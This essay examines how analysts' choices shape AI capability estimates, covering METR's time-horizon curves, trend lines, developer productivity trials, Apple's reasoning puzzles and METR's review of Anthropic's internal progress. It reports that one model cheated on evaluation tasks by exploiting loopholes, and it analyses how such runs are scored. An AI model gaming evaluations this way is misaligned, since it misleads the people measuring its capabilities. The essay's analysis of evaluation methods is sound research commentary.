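A simplified calculation shows that a few runs can greatly change a time horizon estimate. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model passes 90% of eight-hour tasks (odds of 9 to 1) and 24 of 30 runs on sixteen-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1). Extending the line until the odds are even gives a time horizon of about 52 hours. If the model passes two more of the 30 runs, its odds at sixteen hours rise to 6.5 to 1, the line is flatter, and the time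 horizon is about 860 hours, more than 16 times as long.

METR fits all its tasks at once, so two runs would not usually have such a large effect. But it still has to extend the curve well past its longest tasks to reach estimates like 71 or 270 hours, which is why it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The problem also arises even when nobody disputes whether a model cheated. Lee reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, had an interval from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks.

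Discarding runs creates another problem, which André's distinction helps explain. If METR drops the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated but keeps them for Claude Opus 4.6, it gives the two models different tests. Dropping the same tasks for both would be fairer, but it would remove the tasks that best distinguish two strong models. This resembles Karch's finding that a rule applied evenly to both groups can still hide a real difference between them.

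More long tasks would help, because with enough of them an evaluator could discard several and still have honest failures to put an upper bound on the estimate. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The new tasks may also have loopholes, so the evaluator would still need a rule for scoring runs that exploit them.

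### Did METR let the trend decide?

Bakker and Wicherts found it particularly harmful to change an exclusion rule after seeing its effect. METR kept its existing rule, also published the results of the two alternatives, and said that none of the three was a robust measurement. Anyone who wanted to protect the trend could have published only the 11.3-hour result, and few readers would have questioned it, because it followed the standard method and was close to the figures for existing models.

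Although METR could not measure the model's time horizon, it concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

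Transformer defends METR's doubts by comparing them to doubting a scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and more than 3,000 when you put on boots. Doubting the scale is sensible, but only because you already know roughly what boots weigh. METR likewise had to know how large a jump between models is plausible, and some of that knowledge came from its own earlier time-horizon measurements.

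There is a good case for using this knowledge, because jumps of 4.6 doublings between one leading model and the next are rare, if they happen at all, while bugs in test environments are common. An evaluator who ignored this would raise a false alarm every time a model found a new loophole. METR also said that it was using the trend to reach a rough verdict, and it did not use the trend to produce a fourth, corrected estimate. A reader who distrusts the trend can therefore reject the verdict and keep the measurements.

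The case against relying on the trend is that METR's record of earlier models would have been the same even if GPT-5.6 Sol really could complete 270-hour tasks, so the argument that such a jump is implausible would have been just as strong. The trend is a good guide to what is likely, but a safety evaluator can't use it to tell when something unlikely has happened, and a sudden jump is what she most needs to notice.

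The model's scores on other benchmarks could have shown whether it was far ahead of its rivals. If it was, it should also have clearly beaten them on other tests hard enough to show the difference. METR's conclusion is therefore reasonable if the model scored close to other leading models on such tests. Readers cannot check this because METR's post does not name the benchmarks or give the scores.

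OpenAI supplied the scores and had to approve the post. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. But if the scores had pointed to an enormous jump, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from saying so, and it had little reason to block a reassuring conclusion. This is a reason to read the post with caution, even if OpenAI never used its right to block anything. METR itself warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

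Anthropic has had a similar arrangement. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. METR wrote the draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. A developer may need to see a report before publication to protect its trade secrets, but benchmark scores seldom reveal any. If OpenAI had let METR publish the scores it relied on, outsiders could have judged whether the conclusion rested mainly on those scores or on the trend.

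## Changing the statistical model or the trend line

An analyst can change an AI system's time horizon without touching a single run, because the horizon comes from a curve that she fits to the passes and failures. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR gives the formula for its curve:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled human, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%.

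The system succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). Suppose the 50% horizon *h* is 12 hours and the slope β is 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so the task length is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, it would be 3 hours. Two analysts who agree on the 50% horizon but use different slopes can therefore disagree a lot about the 80% horizon.

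METR picks the *h* and β that make the system's record of passes and failures most probable. It fits each system separately and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also subtracted a penalty for steeper slopes, β², which made every curve a little too flat. Analysts often add such penalties on purpose to discourage extreme parameter values and so reduce overfitting, a technique known as regularization. But METR had no good reason to push slopes towards zero.

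A flatter curve lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, odds of 4 to 1. With a slope of 0.6, the curve reaches even odds at about 10 hours. With a slope of 0.55, it reaches them at about 12.4 hours, so restoring the steeper slope cuts the horizon by 19%. For a weak model that passes only 20% of one-hour tasks, the 50% horizon is below one hour, and flattening the curve shortens it further.

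METR fixed the problem by making the penalty so small that it has no practical effect. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while their 80% horizons generally rose.

Neither METR's public log nor the March post records how the mistake was discovered. Eleven days earlier, METR had published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that, as Lee notes, was twice the previous leader's. That surprising result may have prompted the search, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

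The correction is justified either way, because the penalty had no good basis and METR removed it for every model. The correction also made the newest models look less capable, which someone attached to fast progress would not have wanted. METR then looked for other weaknesses in its method, since one clear mistake suggested there might be more.

### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

METR concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6 because it was close to the limit of the task suite, where the curve depends most on assumptions.

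| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

The shared-slope figure is calculated backward from METR's noise-corrected figure. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% across the alternative curves METR tried.

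When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell by a quarter, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The drop seems odd because the change only added successes.

This happens because a confident wrong prediction makes the fit much worse. A curve with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 gives a 1.9% chance of failing a one-minute task. A curve with a horizon of 9 hours and a slope of 0.95, which roughly matches METR's altered result, gives 0.25%. Each failure on a one-minute task is therefore about seven and a half times as probable under the flatter curve, and a few such failures can flatten the whole fit. The curves cross at about five and a half hours. For longer tasks, the flatter curve predicts a higher chance of success, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Failures on very long tasks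 would bring that curve back down, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

An evaluator who thinks Opus 4.6 is very capable might want to excuse these "silly" failures and would probably expect this to raise its horizon. If she dropped the idea when the horizon fell instead, she would be keeping only the corrections that support her view.

The private-task figure depends on very little data. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its runs, compared with 0 to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the 40% drop mainly shows how much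 a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Errors in the human times are a more general problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its human testers fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, since some rank among the longest only because a tester was unusually slow. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to no noise. It considers the result very uncertain.

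An analyst needs a way to choose between curves that doesn't depend on whether she likes the resulting horizon. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, checked how well each curve predicted the missing results, and found that the shared slope did best. This is a good reason to prefer the shared slope, and it would be just as good if the shared slope had raised the horizon.

All the figures in the table lie within METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. But the lowest is 1.2 doublings below the standard estimate, or roughly five months of progress at one doubling every four months. A sceptic and an optimist could therefore disagree by about five months about the same runs without either making an error.

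### How long the tasks take people

METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If two engineers each finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after ten, METR records four hours, although the third attempt suggests that the task takes some people more than ten.

METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and it acknowledges that counting them would raise its estimates of task length. ErnestScribbler's increase of 28 to 47% for failed attempts would by itself raise METR's figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 15 to 18. The correction for noise alone would lower it to under 8. If the two effects multiply, making both corrections gives 10 to 11 hours, close to the original 12. An analyst who knows only about the correction she likes will publish a figure much higher or lower than that.

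Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human completion times are too long. METR recruited many of its testers through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus, so most testers still earned more by working slowly. On issues from METR's own code, its maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. A "five-hour" task might therefore take a specialist one hour.

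This is partly a disagreement about which human should set the standard. METR compares models to a competent newcomer, such as a freelancer, and accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. An employer should use the time of the person the model would replace, whether that is the maintainer of an existing system or a freelancer the employer would otherwise hire.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time does not change. Making all the tasks 40% longer, for example, only makes every model's horizon 40% longer. This is why ErnestScribbler's doubling times hardly changed.

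Witkin replies that the errors are not uniform. Specialists may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case METR has overstated the length of long tasks by more. Suppose that METR's estimates are correct for one-minute tasks, that its ten-hour tasks really take two hours, and that the exaggeration grows steadily in between. A 600-fold increase in the horizon, from one minute to ten hours, would then really be a 120-fold increase, and a doubling time of seven months would become 9.4 months. But if the whole exaggeration arose between one hour and ten, a tenfold increase over that range would really be twofold, and a recent doubling time of four months would become about 13 months. Witkin's objection therefore threatens the recent trend much more than the long-term one.

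The error could also make growth look slower than it is. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, they probably finished the long tasks faster than the people who did the short ones would have, which would make the long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

Witkin also complained that METR's confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times, and expected intervals for those times to be "enormous". When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals for the models' horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors mostly cancel across many tasks, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

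### Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI from the results of 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a statistical method developed for testing people, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They related the tasks' difficulty for AI to human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can change shape to follow the data.

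The spline is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so in this range a task that takes people much longer is hardly any harder for AI. A system needs much less improvement to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be that, according to a METR finding Witkin quotes, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

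To guard against the overfitting that Hitchcock and Sober described, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each curve to four fifths of the task families and scored its predictions for the rest. On all twelve measures, their curves did better than a straight line with a shared slope. The improvement came mainly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of those systems' horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

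This undermines comparisons between the pace of progress in the GPT-4 era and the pace since, because a doubling meant different things in the two periods. The upward trend remains, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured growth has been exponential. Their item-response model gives each system an ability score that is not expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability even where its units are misleading.

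Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than today's. If so, a horizon METR gets by extending the present line could be much too long or much too short.

### Choosing where the trend begins

An analyst then fits a line to the estimated horizons, and its slope depends on how far back the data go. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days without the older models, and 89 days for only the most recent ones. The table applies each rate to a starting horizon of 12 hours.

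| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours |

An optimist can argue that the old models are irrelevant because companies now train models differently, while a sceptic can argue that the recent models are too few to establish a trend. Both arguments are reasonable, so either person can easily choose the trend line's start date after seeing how it changes the result.

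A trend estimated over a short window also depends heavily on the last few models, whose horizons are the least certain. Suppose the true horizon doubles three times in a year, but METR overestimates the last model's horizon by a factor of two. An analyst who compares only the first and last models will count four doublings and estimate a doubling time of three months instead of four. Over seven years with twelve doublings, the same error would only change the estimate from seven months to about six and a half.

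There is still good evidence that the pace increased. As the essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* recounts, METR's original 2025 report suggested from only six models that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Later models kept up the faster pace. METR therefore proposed the bend before it had those results, which is much better than adding one to fit them. The essay also notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, sped up at about the same time.

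This evidence has some weaknesses. The old and new estimates are not strictly comparable, because the update that produced the 89-day figure also changed METR's tasks, adding long ones and removing faulty ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that longer tasks were needed because most of those behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Readers of the essay also noticed that recent 80% horizons had not accelerated as the 50% ones had. In METR's formula, the ratio between the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so they can grow at different rates only if the slopes are changing. Flatter slopes lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% one, and METR's study showed that a few silly failures can flatten a slope. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the fitted curve. Lee likewise thought in April 2026 that the recent acceleration might be a statistical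 artefact.

In November, Newsroom America reported on METR's update by Kinniment and colleagues and gave a doubling time of four months, which is between the two shorter figures in the January table.

Two weeks before that update, METR had claimed more directly that the trend had steepened. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal company data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's benchmark index as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. To allow for doubts about the index, METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3.

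This estimate depends on choices at both ends of the period. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look like an acceleration. At the recent end, the figure includes models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that, from public models alone, one can still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate. Including the unreleased models is sensible because they are part of the company's progress, but the comparison is fair only if older models are also dated from when Anthropic first had them, not from their release. Outsiders cannot fully judge this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

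### Faster than exponential

A constant doubling time gives exponential growth, but some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, at which point the horizon would be infinite. The table compares this with a constant four-month doubling time, with both starting from a one-hour horizon.

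| Time elapsed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 months | 64 hours | 420 hours |
| 36 months | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |

The forecasts differ by about 30% after one year, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon, but by a factor of more than 7,000 after three years. Jonas Moss found the same problem in METR's actual data. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), he fitted four reasonable curves that describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

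The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI speeds up its own development. That year, critics objected that past data gave little support to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. METR's original paper had compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity on a particular date, and the exponential had fitted much better.

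Defenders of faster curves argue that an AI that could do everything people can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This is a good argument that the curve will bend eventually, but not that it has begun to bend. In the discussion thread *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one commenter accepted that growth would become faster than exponential but expected this only in the last few doublings.

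The extra term also makes it easy to keep a forecast when the data contradict it. Suppose the first doubling takes five months instead of the predicted four. With the original 10% reduction, the infinite horizon would now arrive after 50 months. But if the forecaster decides that each doubling will be 12.5% quicker than the last, the total is 5/(1 − 0.875), or 40 months, so the predicted date stays the same despite the slower progress. A sceptic can do the same with an S-shaped curve by raising the ceiling each time a model passes it. METR avoids fitting such a curve because, before any slowdown has appeared, small changes in the data give very different ceilings.

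An analyst can also get a faster trend by redefining the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The comparison with people is useful, but the estimate is fragile because it depends on where the model's reliability curve crosses the human one. When the two curves have nearly the same slope, a small error in either can move the crossing point a long way. The paper does not claim that the human data are good enough for an accurate forecast.

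In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the faster-than-exponential line on an *AI 2027* chart reached four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would reach that by then. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, nearly two doublings short of that line.

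The slower forecasts did badly too. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. By May, METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

In November 2026, two commentators reached opposite conclusions about *AI 2027*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the scenario greatly overestimated AI, because the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which relies on METR's findings at Anthropic, puts progress several months ahead of the scenario. Both observations could be correct,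 because performance on messy work inside OpenAI and scores on Anthropic's benchmark index are different measures. But someone who uses the first measure when progress looks too fast for their forecast, and the second when it looks too slow, can defend any forecast. To prevent this, a forecaster has to name the measure, the success rate and the date beforehand.

### What holds under every analysis

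Time horizons have grown since GPT-4 even under unfavorable assumptions. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's lowest adjusted estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses only private tasks, corrects for noise and allows for occasional silly failures, is 5 hours 9 minutes. That is a 77-fold increase in just under three years, or one doubling every five and a half months. The flat region makes figures like GPT-4's unreliable. If its horizon was really 12 minutes, the doubling time would be about seven and a half months. The stretched scale Witkin describes could lengthen this further, but there would be no growth only if it accounted for the whole 77-fold increase.

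Estimates of the newest model's horizon are much less robust. Reasonable analyses of Opus 4.6 differ by more than a factor of two, and the choice of how to score cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by far more than that. Several measures support the recent acceleration, but its size depends on the starting date, the slope of the curve and which models the analyst includes. No analysis of the existing data can establish whether growth will stay exponential for another three years.

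## Explaining away a study that contradicts the accepted picture

An evaluator who finds no fault in the runs or the curve can still keep her favoured belief by arguing that an unwelcome result means less than it seems to. In each of the three disputes below, both sides had results to explain away, so a reader can ask whether each side's explanation had any support apart from the result, and whether that side would have offered it if the result had gone the other way.

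### Developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers, most of whom had years of experience with their own open-source projects, listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, because developers left to choose would save AI for the tasks that suit it, making it look more useful than it is. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

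The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Outside experts had expected a cut of 38 to 39%, according to METR's summary on a page by the mathematics educator 3Blue1Brown. After finishing, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

The result was also anomalous for METR, which had recently reported that AI systems could complete tasks that take people an hour or two. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly. Becker and colleagues first recalculated the effect with other methods and subsets of the data, and the slowdown persisted. They then examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help. They knew their own code very well, which left less for an assistant to add.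 The projects were large and complex, the models' output was often unreliable, and the models lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects.

Anyone who investigates 20 possible causes of a surprising result will probably find a few that fit, and Becker and colleagues are unlikely to have looked as hard for the causes of a 24% speed-up. But they used the five causes they found to suggest where the slowdown might not apply, such as to people working on unfamiliar code, rather than to explain it away. Other researchers can test those suggestions.

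Some readers suggested that most of the developers may just have needed practice, because the only one who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours had been faster with AI. They may well be right, but one person, picked out after the results were in, is very weak evidence, and the same readers would presumably not have accepted a single slow developer as evidence against a speed-up. On the other side, sceptics who quoted the 19% slowdown as proof that AI coding tools are useless ignored how unusual the developers were and how close the confidence interval came to zero.

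### Whether to play the slowdown down

In an essay on communicating surprising results, METR says it considered making the slowdown less prominent. It could have titled the main graph "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and left readers to learn from the details that the developers had been slower.

There were respectable reasons for doing this. The statistical evidence was much stronger for the gap between what the developers expected and what happened than for the slowdown itself. METR also thought the gap was more likely to hold in other settings, and it suspected that later models and different ways of working might not slow people down. It also worried that readers would see the graph without reading the paper and conclude that AI was useless.

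METR decided against de-emphasising the slowdown, mainly because that choice would have depended on its own view of AI being right. If its researchers were overestimating AI, playing down the result would mislead people. METR was confident that it had measured the effect correctly for the developers in the study, and it thought the result deserved clear reporting partly because the finding was in tension with its earlier work. It therefore put the slowdown in the paper's title and added caveats about who the developers were and what they worked on.

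An evaluator can apply this reasoning to other decisions about a contrary result. Before moving the result out of the headline, she can ask how that would affect readers if her favoured model of capability were wrong. Outsiders have only METR's account of the discussion, but they can see the resulting graph, which many of METR's own researchers must have found uncomfortable.

### The follow-up trial

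METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time a task took when the developer could use AI:

| Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
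| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither group in the second trial showed a clear effect, but both differed from the first trial's average by a little more than two standard errors, assuming the intervals are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent. Even uncorrected, the new figures are therefore some evidence that AI had become more helpful to developers.

METR did correct the estimates, but only qualitatively. It called them a likely lower bound on the true speed-up because the trial was losing the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. More developers were refusing to do half of their work without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

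This support is independent because a developer's reason for withholding a task does not depend on whether METR likes the estimate. The explanation would have been a good one even if the trial had found a large speed-up. It also fits another problem METR noticed. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looked faster than it was.

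The correction is less informative about the size of the effect. The 30 to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. Suppose 40% of the developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, so that a tenth of all tasks were missing. The measured time saving was about 6% overall. Even if AI had cut the time for every missing task to zero, the average saving would have been 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 15%. A much larger true effect would require far more missing tasks, or missing developers who gained a great deal. METR thought a minority of developers and tasks were affected.

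The 6% comes from TFD's (2026) reanalysis of METR's published data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD also tested a prediction of METR's explanation. If developers can tell which tasks AI will help with and withhold them, then among the tasks they did submit, speed-ups should be largest where they expected AI to save the most time. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's explanation only slightly, because TFD gave no intervals and deliberately chose a threshold that made the difference large. TFD then assumed that half of the sample was missing and that the missing half resembled the biggest gainers, which raised the estimated speed-up to about 20%. TFD offered this as a rough exercise that leaned towards high values, not as a best guess.

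METR had also worsened the selection by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer who might have agreed to work without AI for $150 may refuse for $50, which would bias the estimate in the direction METR describes. But others may have left because their time was worth more than $50 an hour. If these were the most expert developers, and if experts gain least from AI on their own code, as the first trial suggested, losing them would make AI look more helpful than it is. METR believes, based on its interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection. But it cannot separate the effect of those expectations from that of the pay cut using data from this trial, because both changed together.

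The time records have a similar weakness. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and they found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. The more of this waiting time is counted, the slower AI looks. Developers also chose different kinds of task once they had agents, so the time saved on those tasks may not bring an equal gain in value.

The missing tasks lower the estimate, but the pay cut and the time records could shift it either way, so "lower bound" is too strong a term for the whole trial. METR hedged the term with "likely" and called its central estimate a bad proxy for the real effect. It also published the raw figures next to its explanation, so readers who doubt the explanation still have the figures. METR planned further trials that would test the explanation. A short trial with higher pay should lose fewer developers and tasks, and if METR is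 right, it should find a larger speed-up with the same AI tools.

The second trial also bears on the causes that Becker and colleagues had proposed for the slowdown. METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where AI should have helped more according to their explanation. The new developers gained less than the returning ones. The difference is only about one standard error, so it may mean nothing, but it does not confirm the prediction.

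### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 the optimists had a study to explain away. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning models", which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. The study used four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

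The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity, and sceptics took this as confirmation that the models had never really reasoned.

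Critics replied that the models had run out of tokens. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Apple's researchers required the models to list every move. The table assumes 10 tokens per move. Its last column gives the chance that a model with 99.9% accuracy on each move gets the whole list right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
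| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

The models could output only about 64,000 tokens, which is too few to list the moves for 15 disks. It is enough for 10, but they had mostly begun to fail by then. The output limit therefore explains the failures on the largest towers but not where the collapse began. The last column supports a better objection, which is that even a model that follows the method correctly and rarely makes a mistake will seem to collapse as the list gets longer. A sharp drop in perfect solutions therefore need not mean that the model's reasoning has broken down.

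Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river without anyone being left with the wrong company. For the larger versions, Apple's researchers used a boat that holds three, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, but they still scored the models as failing. This objection is mathematical, so it holds whatever one believes about AI. It doesn't account for every failure on the puzzle, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

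A program that searches for solutions would have identified the impossible versions before any model was tested on them. A score of zero did not prompt Shojaee and colleagues to check, perhaps because it fitted their results on the other puzzles. They would surely have checked if a model had scored 100% on those versions.

Many optimists were no more careful about the reply. Alex Lawsen set out several of these objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper with the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. He also reported that models succeeded on the 15-disk tower when he asked for a program that prints the moves. He later explained that he had written the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but by then people had shared it widely as a refutation. Asking for a program also changed the test. The Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise in programming textbooks,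 so a model can recall the program without being able to work through the moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be very long. The models still struggled at around eight disks, which suggests that the output limit was not the whole explanation. On River Crossing, the researchers used only solvable versions, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size implies, because with so many pairs the boat must hold at least four, and repeating a short pattern of crossings then gets everyone across.

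The River Crossing failures came largely from puzzles that had no solution, but the Tower of Hanoi failures were partly real, so each side was right about one of the two tasks.

Later systems have solved far larger puzzles than those on which the models Apple tested failed. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built on a small language model had solved a 20-disk tower, listing more than a million moves without a mistake. They gave the model the method, asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. Much of this success can fairly be credited to the harness, but the models of 2026 routinely work as agents that write and run programs, and GPT-6 Astra did well on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles even with the less helpful of its two harnesses. Apple's results fairly describe how some 2025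 models coped with long lists of moves, but they were a poor guide to what reasoning models would soon be able to do.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The dispute of November 2026 is over two sets of measurements, METR's and the writer Ramez Naam's, each of which looks odd in light of the other.

METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, whose models it estimated were improving about twice as fast as before. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and efficiency, and internal analyses, and interviewed about 15 people. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, they attribute about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the models were in fact improving at the measured 1.9 times their earlier rate, this would mean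 that without AI they would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it reported that they did. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Some readers might therefore be less convinced than METR was if they saw the evidence.

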